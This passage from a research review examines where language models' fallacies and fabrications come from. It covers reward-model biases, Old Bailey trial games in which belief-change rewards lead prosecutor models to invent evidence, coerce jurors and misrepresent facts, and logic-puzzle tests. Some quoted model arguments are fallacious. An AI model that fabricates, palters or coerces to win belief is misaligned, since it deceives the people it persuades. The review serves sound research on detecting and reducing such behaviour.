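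In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such biases in 2,500 comparisons from a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses contained a list, that response was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. Under the formula for the new odds, with β at 0.1, even the smaller preference would raise the share of responses containing jargon from 5 per cent to about 24 per cent.

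The researchers then tested four reward models trained on this collection. They rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and asked three people to judge each pair. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges more than half the time. Across all five features, adding the feature had a correlation with being preferred of 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

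So the reward models favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked. One likely reason is that jargon often appears in responses that are better in other ways, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Reward models could come to reward fallacies in the same way. If knowledgeable answers tend to make confident causal claims, a reward model might learn to favour such claims even when they are unfounded, even if nobody who supplied the preference data was persuaded by a false cause. Flattery was an exception, since the reward models favoured it about as much as people did. Vagueness may be the closest example of a fault that people don't notice. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false and so lose fewer comparisons, but they didn't test this.

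The reward models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent when researchers added comparisons in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. Preference data can therefore change what a reward model favours, but this result doesn't prove that the original data caused the problem.

Correcting the data may be difficult. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models can favour the writing style of particular families of language models, probably because those families wrote so many of the responses in open preference data. Some of what looks like human taste may therefore reflect which models the developers sampled. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another, and that sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely to replace a bias towards length. A model that is no longer rewarded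 for long arguments might then learn to make short ones with unjustified certainty.

None of this research on reward models measured fallacies, but the rewriting method would work well for studying them. Researchers could add a false-cause fallacy to a sound argument and see whether people and reward models preferred the new version. They could also keep the pairs of responses in a preference dataset and replace only the judgments, using people with more time and training in logic. If a model trained on the new judgments committed fewer fallacies, the difference would come from the judgments and not the text of the responses. Deleting the pairs in which a fallacious response won would not separate these two causes, because each deletion would remove both a bad argument and a judgment that favoured it.

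## Training models to change beliefs

People can approve of an argument that hasn't changed their minds, so a model trained on approval learns to persuade only indirectly. Wei and colleagues rewarded models for changing a belief, using their games built from Old Bailey trials. The models invented far more evidence after this training. Tuning them beforehand on examples free of such tactics reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. This is good evidence that the reward is a source of fabrications, but weaker evidence about fallacies, which the researchers didn't count. The results also depend partly on a juror who was told that the prosecutor's evidence was reliable.

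### Rewarding a prosecutor for belief change

The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and another 100 for testing. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which the prosecutor can see and the juror can't. A judge can check every claim in a speech against this list, so fabrications are much easier to identify than in an open debate, where a surprising claim may just be new to the judge.

Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The reward for a game was

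r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and r_f is a score for correct formatting. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1, so the most that a prosecutor could gain was 0.5 with the first and 0.9 with the second.

With the stubborn juror, 100 steps of training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. By the end of an average game, the juror was about 96 per cent sure of guilt. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25 per cent. This increase is smaller partly because repeated uses of a tactic within a game count only once.

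Wei and colleagues divide their 11 misaligned tactics into distortive and coercive ones. The distortive tactics are false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The coercive tactics include threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the rules to make conviction easier, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to adopt. In the stolen-bag case, for example, the model wrote that the evidence now put the probability of guilt above 90 per cent. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion increased the most.

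None of the 11 is simply "fallacy", but some of the speeches contain fallacies. In another case, Thomas Stone was on trial over forged signatures on two £20 bills. He had written to the man who took the bills that the signatures weren't genuine, and he claimed that somebody called Westbrook had sent them to him. The trained 8B model argued as follows:

1. Stone admitted that the signatures were not genuine.
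2. Therefore, Stone confessed to forging them.

Line 2 doesn't follow, because a man can know that a signature is forged without having forged it. Wei and colleagues class this as misrepresentation, which is also reasonable, since the speech describes the letter as a confession. But they give no totals for the judge's separate list, which includes unjustified conclusions. Counting the fallacies on that list before and after training would be an easy way to find out whether rewarding belief change makes fallacies more common.

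The counts of misaligned tactics are probably more reliable than most counts of fallacies. Doctoral students reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95 per cent of them (Cohen's kappa 0.81). However, they saw those verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. The 30 games came only from models before training and models trained with a penalty on misaligned tactics, so the check didn't cover the models that fabricated the most.

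The habit carried over to two conversations that weren't part of the training. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using a list that says whether it has features such as a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels, using up to five statements about things like protein and herbal tea. Both models made many more fabricated claims after the courtroom training, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. Some of these claims may have been true, because the judge would count even a correct figure about protein as false if it wasn't on the nutritionist's list.

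### Which tactics moved the juror

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to find out which tactics the reward favoured. Some games used the ordinary prompt, some used a prompt that listed all the permitted and forbidden tactics, and the rest used a prompt that told the model to use just one of the 42. The judge recorded which tactics appeared in each game.

A simple correlation between tactics and final beliefs would be misleading, because some cases are easier to win than others and some prompts produce better speeches. The researchers therefore adjusted the final belief y in each game:

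ỹ = y − a − b

Here a is the effect of the prompt and the model, and b is the effect of the case. Suppose games with a certain prompt and model usually end with the juror at 0.6, and a particular case usually ends 0.2 lower than others. The expected result is 0.4, so a game that ends at 0.5 has an adjusted belief of +0.1. The researchers made the same adjustment to the record of whether each tactic appeared, then correlated the two adjusted figures.

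Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly correlated with larger shifts in belief, and training had increased their use the most. But logical appeal and anchoring, which Wei and colleagues class as acceptable, also correlated with larger shifts. The reward therefore favoured some good tactics as well as some bad ones. The researchers conclude that training could reinforce whichever effective tactics were easiest to find.

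Fabrication may have increased so much partly because the evidence was fixed. A prosecutor can prove only so much with 15 real items, however cleverly arranged, but an invented confession can supply whatever is missing. Logical appeals were probably already common before training, so they had less room to increase.

But the definition of "logical appeal" covers any use of logic, reasoning or a logical format, valid or not, so the inference from Stone's letter to his guilt could qualify. The high correlation may therefore come from sound arguments, fallacies that look sound, or both.

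The correlations also don't show what caused the juror to change its mind. The researchers analysed each tactic separately, but tactics occur together. A speech that invents a confession will often reason from it, so the analysis may attribute the confession's effect to the reasoning. Comparing games by the single tactic each prompt required would give better evidence, because the researchers, not the model, chose that tactic. That comparison would still be imperfect, since the models didn't always follow their instructions.

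### Clean examples, same reward

If models fabricate because they have seen bad examples, showing them good ones should help. Wei and colleagues tested this by tuning each model on 614 games in which the judge had found no misaligned tactics. The games came from the original model in one version and from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model, in the other. The researchers also put the full list of permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt. The table shows how much the number of misaligned tactics per game changed before any reward training.

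| Preparation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| List of tactics in the prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| List, and clean games from the model itself | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| List, and clean games from GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% |

The researchers then trained all these models for 100 steps with the original reward, and the models quickly went back to misaligned tactics. Those tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's games still used fewer of these tactics than the untuned models did at the same step, so the examples had some lasting effect.

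This is the closest existing test of clean data with an unchanged reward, and the result is what the reward explanation predicts. The judge found no fabrications in the examples the model had most recently imitated, but reward training brought the fabrications back.

But the researchers cleaned only the instruction data, not the pretraining text, which presumably includes many courtroom dramas with last-minute confessions. The tuned models also still used misaligned tactics before reward training began. Halving the odds of a tactic lowers its log-odds by only 0.7. In the ideal case, with β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.07, or about 7 percentage points of the juror's belief, would cancel that out. The experiment shows that modest cleaning doesn't withstand this reward, but it didn't test a model that had never learned to fabricate.

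The examples may also have contained fallacies. A game had to be free of the 11 misaligned tactics to pass, but a speech could avoid all of them and still jump to conclusions from real evidence. A similar experiment on fallacies would need a judge that checked the inferences.

Another limitation is that no run rewarded a goal other than belief change. Wen and colleagues included such a control, which rewarded correct answers instead of approval. Here, a suitable control might reward the prosecutor for bringing the juror's belief closer to what the complete evidence supports. Without one, we can't rule out that some of the increase came from reinforcement learning in general. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the tactics that increased most were among those associated with the largest shifts in belief.

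### Penalizing misaligned tactics

Wei and colleagues also tried making misaligned tactics costly. They changed the reward to

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f − 0.3 Σ x_k

where x_k is 1 if the judge finds misaligned tactic k anywhere in the game, and 0 otherwise. Each tactic therefore cost as much as 30 percentage points of the juror's belief, and three would wipe out the largest possible gain from the stubborn juror.

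After 200 training steps, the models given only the list of tactics in their prompt used about 57 per cent (4B) and 55 per cent (8B) fewer misaligned tactics. The models first tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's games used 72 per cent (4B) and 61 per cent (8B) fewer. These clean examples therefore helped more when the reward no longer counteracted them. Tuning a model on its own clean games made little difference to the final result.

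The models also became less persuasive than they would have been without the penalty. Training with the original reward and prompt had increased the shifts in belief they produced by about 76 per cent for the 4B model and 132 per cent for the 8B model. With the penalty, the increases were only 27 and 26 per cent, or 31 and 49 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini's examples. The trade-offs were similar with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor, and with a model from another developer, DeepSeek, as the juror.

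The penalty reduced coercion much more than distortion, possibly because it depends on whether a tactic appears, not on how often. Once a model has invented one witness, a second witness and a forged letter don't increase the penalty. A penalty for each false claim might work better, though the judge would then have to count false claims accurately throughout training. Coercive language may also be easier to drop, because a prosecutor can stop telling the juror what to believe without losing any evidence.

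As with any added remedy, the penalty's effect is little evidence of where the tactics came from. The penalty might also replace one fault with another. In the stolen-bag case, the 4B model trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples no longer invented a confession or a video. It relied on real evidence, including a remark by one of the accused on arrest that nobody should make a fuss about "a job of this kind". The model argued that only someone aware of wrongdoing would say this, although an innocent man might well say it about a drunken misunderstanding. It also claimed there was no innocent explanation for the locked room. After two speeches, the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt reached 82 per cent. The penalty doesn't cover weak inferences like these, so a model could learn to make more of them as it gives up fabrication. One game isn't enough to show that this happened,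 but a study that counted only fabrications would miss it.

### A juror who trusts the evidence

The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that anything revealed was "always true". Someone who believed this would be right to convict after hearing of a signed confession. So the juror wasn't necessarily reasoning badly when it rewarded fabrications. It needed a way to check the facts, and better logic might not have helped it.

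The stubborn juror's instructions also required overwhelming, corroborated evidence. If the real evidence falls short of that, a prosecutor can meet the requirement only by being dishonest. After training, the 4B model used false information in 73 per cent of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn one. So the receiver affects how often a model fabricates, even when the reward formula is the same.

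Different weaknesses in the receiver should encourage different faults in the arguments. A juror who reasons well but can't check facts rewards fabrication, while one who has the evidence list but reasons badly would reward fallacies. If the people and models that a persuasive system will encounter are more like the second juror, the Old Bailey results may understate the problem of fallacies and overstate that of fabrication.

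### Are models persuaded by fallacies?

An early experiment suggested that fallacies work very well on models. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 tried to persuade other models of 200 claims on controversial topics, such as whether declawing cats should be illegal. In some debates it argued normally, and in others a second model rewrote its arguments to include fallacies. The fallacious arguments were 41 per cent more likely than the logical ones to persuade GPT-3.5, and 69 per cent more likely to persuade GPT-4.

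However, the rewriting model could also use false information, so some of the extra persuasion may have come from fabrications. The topics also have no agreed right answer, and *Truth or Sophistry?* points out that a model that changes its mind on one may only have moved from one reasonable opinion to another.

*Truth or Sophistry?* uses factual questions instead, and tests a model in three steps. It first checks that the model knows the correct answer. It then states the false answer without any argument, and drops the question if the model accepts it. Finally, it presents up to three arguments for the false answer, all with the same type of fallacy, and repeats the question after each one. The score after k arguments is

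LFR@k = (questions on which the model has not adopted the false answer) / (questions that passed the first two steps)

where LFR stands for logical fallacy resistance, and saying "I'm not sure" counts as resisting. Larger models generally did better. Across all the questions, the average score after three arguments was 60 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, 70 per cent for the 70-billion version and 77 per cent for the 405-billion version.

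The models had different weaknesses. The table gives scores after three arguments on one of the four sets of questions. Equivocation means changing the meaning of a word partway through an argument.

| Receiver | Average of ten fallacies | Appeal to authority | Equivocation | False cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 70% | 81% | 19% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 23% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 39% | 65% | 80% |
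| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 74% | 92% | 95% |

If a model were rewarded for persuading GPT-4, it might cite more and more authorities, real or invented. Equivocation would work better than appeals to authority on the large Llama model, and false causes would work fairly poorly on either model. *Truth or Sophistry?* suggests that GPT-4's susceptibility to appeals to authority is a side effect of RLHF, but it doesn't compare the model before and after RLHF.

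These scores don't isolate the effect of faulty inference either. The models that wrote the arguments used real facts from Wikipedia and false "facts" that another model had made up. A receiver that rejects a false claim on its own may still accept it when invented evidence supports it. The experiment had no control set of arguments that reasoned correctly from the same invented facts. If such arguments were just as persuasive, the fallacies wouldn't be what changed the receivers' answers.

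Receivers may also be somewhat easier to persuade of the truth. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered difficult multiple-choice questions and then faced three rounds of persuasion. It gave up 51 per cent of its correct answers when the persuasion was misleading, but 85 per cent of its wrong answers when the persuasion supported the correct one. Part of the difference could be that GPT-4o was already less confident in its wrong answers. A reward based on such a receiver would favour true conclusions, though a model assigned to argue the false side would still often succeed.

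### Models and people as receivers

Developers who want to train a persuasive model often use another model as the receiver, because testing every argument on people is slow and expensive. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from Change My View to check how well models can stand in for people. They paired 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's mind with replies to the same posts that hadn't. Eight models then played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

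The models disagreed with the real posters about 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The best of them, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of only 0.18. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so using several models as receivers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

According to Chen and colleagues, models give too much weight to credibility and too little to emotion. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility persuaded people 57 per cent of the time and models 66 per cent. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42 per cent of the time and models 24 per cent. But there were only about 60 of these, 1 per cent of the sample, so the human figure could easily be wrong by 10 points. The evidence about credibility is also indirect, because credibility hardly ever appeared alone.

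If the pattern is real, whether a model is trained to persuade other models or people should affect which bad arguments it learns. Training against models would favour impressive credentials, which may be easiest to produce by inventing them. Training against people would favour emotional appeals more, and might also favour overconfidence, since replies with more words like "certainly" were slightly more persuasive to people but not to models.

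All eight models also became harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the unsuccessful replies as the poster and 17 per cent as an observer. In the Old Bailey games, the prosecutor addresses the juror directly, so the same model might have been more sceptical as an observer.

We therefore can't assume that training models to persuade people would have produced the same fabrications. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims helped to persuade people. Their participants had no assurance that the models were telling the truth, and many had probably heard that chatbots make things up. The Old Bailey juror did have that assurance, which could explain much of the difference.

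Training can also produce better habits. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a persuader against a simulated receiver that had to follow set principles when it changed its mind. The persuader learned to find out what the receiver believed before trying to change it. This can't be credited to the receiver alone, because the persuader also earned rewards at each stage of the conversation, based on the receiver's beliefs. To isolate the receiver's influence, researchers could repeat the Old Bailey training with the same prosecutor and reward, but let the juror see the evidence list. Fabrications should then become much rarer, and any increase in fallacies would be easier to see.

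## Tests of the model's own reasoning

In the Old Bailey games, the reward and the juror both influenced what the prosecutor wrote. If the reasoning explanation is right, a model should make bad inferences even when it has no audience. Logic puzzles are a good test of this because they have right answers and involve nobody to persuade. Models make many of the same mistakes on these puzzles as people do. But models can sometimes recognise a fault in their own arguments and still leave it in, which an inability to reason wouldn't explain.

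### An inference that people get wrong

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, who tested early GPT models on such puzzles, begin with a hand of cards:

1. The hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack.
2. The hand contains an ace.
3. Therefore, the hand contains a queen.

Most people in experiments draw this conclusion, but it doesn't follow, because the hand could contain an ace, a king and a jack without a queen. Psychologists call such mistakes illusory inferences.

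According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, which Koralus developed with colleagues, people make this mistake because they treat line 1 as a question and line 2 as its answer ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). The question is whether the hand has an ace and a queen or a king and a jack. Only the first alternative mentions an ace, so people keep it, drop the other and conclude that there is a queen.

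The same shortcut often gives the right result, as in modus ponens, the step from "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace" to "there is a king". The table compares the two inferences.

| | Illusory inference | Modus ponens |
|---|---|---|
| Question raised by the first premise | Ace and queen, or king and jack? | Ace and king, or no ace? |
| Answer given by the second premise | Ace | Ace |
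| What the shortcut keeps | Ace and queen | Ace and king |
| What is logically possible | Ace and queen, or ace, king and jack | Ace and king |
| Conclusion from the shortcut | Queen (wrong) | King (right) |

People can avoid the mistake by asking whether a king-and-jack hand might also contain an ace. The answer "ace" then leaves two alternatives, and only one of them has a queen. In the theory, a conclusion is in equilibrium if no further question of this kind would overturn it, and conclusions in equilibrium are always logically correct.

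The theory also predicts that the order of the premises matters, because a statement can't answer a question that nobody has raised yet. Experiments have confirmed that people make the mistake less often when they learn about the ace first.

The same error could occur in a campaign speech. Suppose a candidate says that either the new bus route brought strangers and crime, or the mill closed and wages fell. She points out that strangers have arrived and concludes that crime has risen. Her audience may well agree, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because strangers could have come in a year when the mill closed, wages fell and crime stayed the same.

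### More mistakes, or more human mistakes?

In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of 61 problems in logic, probability and decision-making. They posed each problem in two ways, once by asking what, if anything, followed from the premises, and once by stating the conclusion the theory predicts and asking whether it followed. In the table, a human-like fallacy is a wrong answer that the theory predicts. The third row is calculated from the first two.

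| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Gave a human-like fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Human-like share of wrong answers | 41% | 63% | about 95% |
| Accepted the fallacy when asked about it | 18% | 23% | 20% |

Human-like fallacies nearly doubled between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though GPT-4 gave slightly more correct answers. Almost all of GPT-4's mistakes were ones that people make.

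GPT-4 also produced significantly more fallacies than it accepted. It therefore committed some fallacies that it could recognise, even though nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. People also answer differently when they draw a conclusion themselves than when they judge one they are given. This result weakens a test for the reward explanation that treats faults a model can detect but still commits as a sign that training rewarded them. Such faults can also arise because nothing prompts the model to check its answer.

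The problems came from a book about the erotetic theory, and some were famous enough that the models may have seen them in training. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a program to generate 383 new problems. The problems had unfamiliar settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory where "cosmic dust" might be "time-bending", and the models were told that perhaps nothing followed from the premises. The researchers kept only problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, so a model that reasoned exactly as the theory describes would get every one wrong.

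They tested 38 models, from early small ones to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculated for each

human-like share = (wrong answers that the theory predicts) / (all wrong answers)

The share of mistakes that were human-like tended to be higher in models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, the study's measure of capability (ρ = 0.36, p = 0.03). Models answered 41 per cent of the problems correctly on average, ranging from 19 to 92 per cent, and their accuracy was unrelated to their Arena scores.

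The trend is fairly weak. If the share of mistakes that are human-like rises while the total number of mistakes stays the same, the number of human-like fallacies should also rise, but Richardson and colleagues found no significant trend in that number. The test of correctness was also lenient, since it accepted any conclusion that followed from the premises, even a repeated premise. A weak model that drew only safe conclusions could therefore do as well as a strong one that attempted harder inferences.

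The effect of premise order is clearer. When the researchers reversed the premises, the models often gave a correct answer where they had previously committed a fallacy. This happened for 46 per cent of the fallacies from the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT and for 50 per cent of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The number of fallacies changed by a statistically significant amount for 27 of the 38 models. The order of the premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them, so these models were not simply applying the rules of logic with occasional slips.

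### Learning bad inferences from good ones

If people use the same shortcut in good and bad inferences, a model might not need to see any bad ones to learn them. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary correct inferences and common fallacies come from the same procedure.
2. A model trained on enough correct inferences will learn that procedure.
3. Therefore, the model will commit the fallacies as well, even if its training text contains none.

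Modus ponens shows how this could happen. The logically correct rule keeps every alternative compatible with the new information, while the shortcut keeps only those that mention it. In modus ponens, both rules drop the "no ace" alternative and give the answer "king", so a model trained only on such examples would predict them equally well with either rule. The rules differ only when an alternative is compatible with the new information but doesn't mention it, as in the illusory inference.

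Line 2 is therefore the weak point. A model can learn the shortcut from correct examples of this kind, but it doesn't have to. The corpus also contains logic textbooks, in which the two rules give different answers and the author explains which is right. For a model to learn the shortcut anyway, the shortcut would have to be easier to learn than the other rule, or fit everyday text so much better that a few textbooks make little difference.

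If the argument is right, a model can produce some fallacies without having copied them from its training corpus or been rewarded for them. Removing unsound arguments from the corpus would do little to reduce these fallacies, because the model would still learn the shortcut from the sound arguments that remained. Making the model consider the alternatives it had dropped should help more, and Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report preliminary evidence that prompts based on the theory reduce these mistakes.

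The same idea could apply to the fallacies common in persuasive arguments, although neither study tested this. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure copper can reasonably generalise to all pure copper, because the samples are alike. Scientific writing contains many such generalisations from a single case. A model that learned to generalise from one case, but not that the cases must be alike, might generalise from one successful cannabis smoker to all cannabis smokers.

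The evidence fits this account but doesn't favour it over ordinary imitation. Human text contains fallacies, so a model that predicted it better would reproduce more of them, probably along with the effects of premise order. The alchemist's problems make it unlikely that models were copying particular arguments, but they could still have learned a fallacious pattern from fallacious examples. Richardson and colleagues make no causal claim, but they mention that stronger models may have trained on more fallacious human reasoning, or that preference training may have made models reason more alike. The models also differed in size, data and training, and nobody had controlled which inferences they learned from.

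Preference training and instruction tuning are serious possible causes because both studies tested only fully trained models. In the cross-tuning experiment, models tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions only after instruction tuning, though the base models may have been unable to do the task.

### Writing out the reasoning

If fallacies come from hasty inference, a model should commit fewer when it reasons in writing before it answers. Liang and colleagues tested whether such reasoning reduces misleading language. They compared models' normal answers with the answers the models gave when instructed to reason first, using their BullshitEval benchmark of 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants.

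When models reasoned first, they consistently used more empty rhetoric and more paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric increased by 20.9 per cent and paltering by 11.5 per cent. Most models used fewer weasel words, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more. Unverified claims increased by 16.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B.

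This is some evidence against the idea that these models argued badly only because they hadn't reasoned first. Paltering may even be easier after reasoning, because a model that has listed the relevant facts can choose the most flattering ones. But the instruction to reason may also have changed the style or length of the answers. In addition, a model judged the answers using categories on which human raters barely agreed. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and most had no special training in long reasoning. Telling such a model to think first may have quite different effects from training it to reason.

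The puzzle results weakly suggest that such training helps with inference. Richardson and colleagues' significance tests imply that o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, made only about two human-like fallacies across all the puzzles, compared with about 65 for GPT-4o. However, the same tests imply only about six for the first version of Mistral's small model, which had the lowest Arena score of the 38 models. That model presumably made many other kinds of mistakes, so a low count of human-like fallacies doesn't by itself show good reasoning.

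Changing a model's goal can also affect its rhetoric without further training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, all four kinds of misleading language increased. Unverified claims rose by 26.1 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On political questions, adding a left- or right-wing viewpoint to the prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of paltering from 0 to 19 per cent and its rate of empty rhetoric from 4 to 36 per cent. These prompts gave the models a side to defend but presumably did not change their ability to reason.

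Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. A model can do something similar if it picks a position to suit its audience and then looks for arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' opinions on subjective questions, then introduced a judge with the opposite outlook and let the models choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

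The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. In direct comparisons, though, their arguments against those opinions received higher ratings for quality, which we wouldn't expect if taking that side forced them into bad reasoning. A high rating doesn't mean that an argument is sound, since evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved of arguments for wrong answers. But the result does suggest that insincerity and poor argument are separate problems.

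### Why the written reasoning may not show the cause

The source of a fallacy would be much easier to find if a model's chain of thought reliably recorded how the model reached its answer. But the chain and the answer could be related in several ways. The model may work out its answer in the chain, so that changing the chain would change the answer. The answer may already be fixed before the chain begins, in which case the chain is a justification after the fact. Or part of the prompt, such as a hint about the reader's politics, may influence the answer without appearing in the chain.

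Models can give answers and reasons that have little to do with each other. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica found that GPT-3 often gave a correct answer followed by a nonsensical justification. Because the justification came after the answer, the model can't have used it to reach that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did.

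The formula for ideal reward training shows another limit on what we can learn from a chain. Let c be the chain of thought and y the speech that follows it, and suppose that the reward depends only on the speech. Treating the chain and the speech as a single response gives

π*(c,y|x) = π0(c,y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Adding this up over all possible chains gives the probability of the speech:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

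Dividing the first equation by the second removes the reward:

π*(c|x,y) = π0(c|x,y)

In the ideal case, reward training therefore changes how often the model makes each speech, but not which chains of thought go with a given speech. Suppose a model invents a confession in one game in 1,000 before training, and usually writes down a plan to do so first. After training, it may invent confessions in half its games, preceded by the same kind of plan. The plan would look equally damning in both models, so we couldn't tell from reading it whether the reward had made the fabrication common. We would have to count fabrications before and after training.

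Real training only approximates this result. In the Old Bailey games, training would have favoured a chain that misdescribed the evidence if it led to more convincing speeches.

### Whether a model can recognise its fabrications

Wei and colleagues asked their models about the fabrications directly instead of relying on the chain of thought. One example is from the trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a panic about a ghost in Hammersmith. The model playing the prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing, although this was not in the evidence.

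The researchers collected sets of 100 fabricated claims from checkpoints at steps 0, 50 and 100 of training with the original reward. They then asked each checkpoint in two ways whether the claims in each set were true. In the direct version, the model saw the case, the evidence and the claim. In the in-role version, it saw the game up to just before the fabrication, and then the judge interrupted and required it to answer truthfully for the court record. The error rate was the share of fabricated claims that the model called true.

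The results had three patterns:

- Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as fabricated, whichever checkpoint judged them.
- Later checkpoints were worse at recognising the same fabricated claims.
- Models made more errors in role than when asked directly.

The first pattern fits the reward explanation, because training made the prosecutor's inventions more blatant even though the model had often been able to recognise such claims as false. The second pattern suggests a failure of judgment that developed during training with the reward. If that pattern is real, the reward and reasoning explanations are both partly right about these fabrications, because the reward damaged an ability that might have prevented them.

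However, the second pattern may not reflect a loss of ability. All the claims in these sets were fabricated, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" to everything would make more errors even if it could still tell real evidence from invented evidence as well as before. Such a shift wouldn't be surprising, because training had repeatedly rewarded these models for asserting things to a juror. Including genuine evidence in the sets would have distinguished the two possibilities.

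The in-role results are ambiguous too. Wei and colleagues suggest that pressure in the role makes the model hallucinate more. But the role also calls for defending the claim, so a model still playing the prosecutor might tell the judge that the claim is true even if it can recognise that it is false. The judge's demand for a truthful answer may have reduced this problem, but that demand was also part of the game.

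Some chains of thought contain more direct signs that ignorance wasn't the problem. When the prompt listed the forbidden tactics, the models could identify them in their chains of thought but still used them in their speeches. The models therefore had information about the rules, but they may not have recognised that their own speeches broke them. For example, a model could know that inventing evidence is forbidden and still misremember what the evidence was.

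### Training a model to detect fabrications

Wei and colleagues then tested whether a model that was better at detecting fabrications would produce fewer misaligned tactics. During the persuasion training, they added a second task in which the model saw a game and a claim and had to say whether the claim was true. The quantity to minimise became

L = L_persuasion + λ · L_detection

where L_detection is the average of −log π(l | c, e), the penalty for giving a low probability to the correct label l for claim e after conversation c. The researchers adjusted λ throughout training so that the detection task always had a quarter as much influence on each update as the persuasion task.

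The fabricated claims averaged about 10 words and the real items of evidence about 33, so a model could have learned to tell them apart by length alone. To prevent this, the researchers also included real evidence with one detail changed, which they labelled false, and paraphrased evidence, which they labelled true. Each of the four kinds had 481 examples, so a model that always answered "false" would have been right only half the time.

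The models became nearly perfect at identifying fabrications in new cases, but they used almost as many misaligned tactics per game as models without the extra task. Penalizing misaligned tactics greatly reduced their use without making the models significantly better at detecting fabrications.

This is the best evidence that poor detection wasn't what sustained the tactics. If the models had used them mainly because they couldn't tell real evidence from invented evidence, near-perfect detection should have made a clear difference, but it didn't. The penalty also improved behaviour without better detection, which suggests that better detection wasn't necessary.

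The remaining fabrications may not all have been deliberate. A model may classify a claim correctly when asked about it and still not use that ability while writing a 500-word speech. The number of misaligned tactics is also a crude measure because it counts each tactic at most once per game, so detection training could have halved the invented claims in a game without changing it. There was also no reason to expect the training to reduce tactics such as telling the juror what to believe, which don't require false evidence.

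The experiment also does not show whether models can recognise their own fallacies. A model can find a fabrication by comparing a claim with a list, but it would have to assess an inference to see that Thomas Stone's letter about the forged bills was not a confession to forging them. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's comparison comes closer to testing this ability because it required models to judge whether a conclusion followed. GPT-4 accepted fewer fallacies than it committed, but it accepted one in five.

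### Persuading without understanding

de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked whether models need to understand arguments to persuade people. They found that models could debate coherently and change people's minds, but that models couldn't reliably assess the arguments in those debates.

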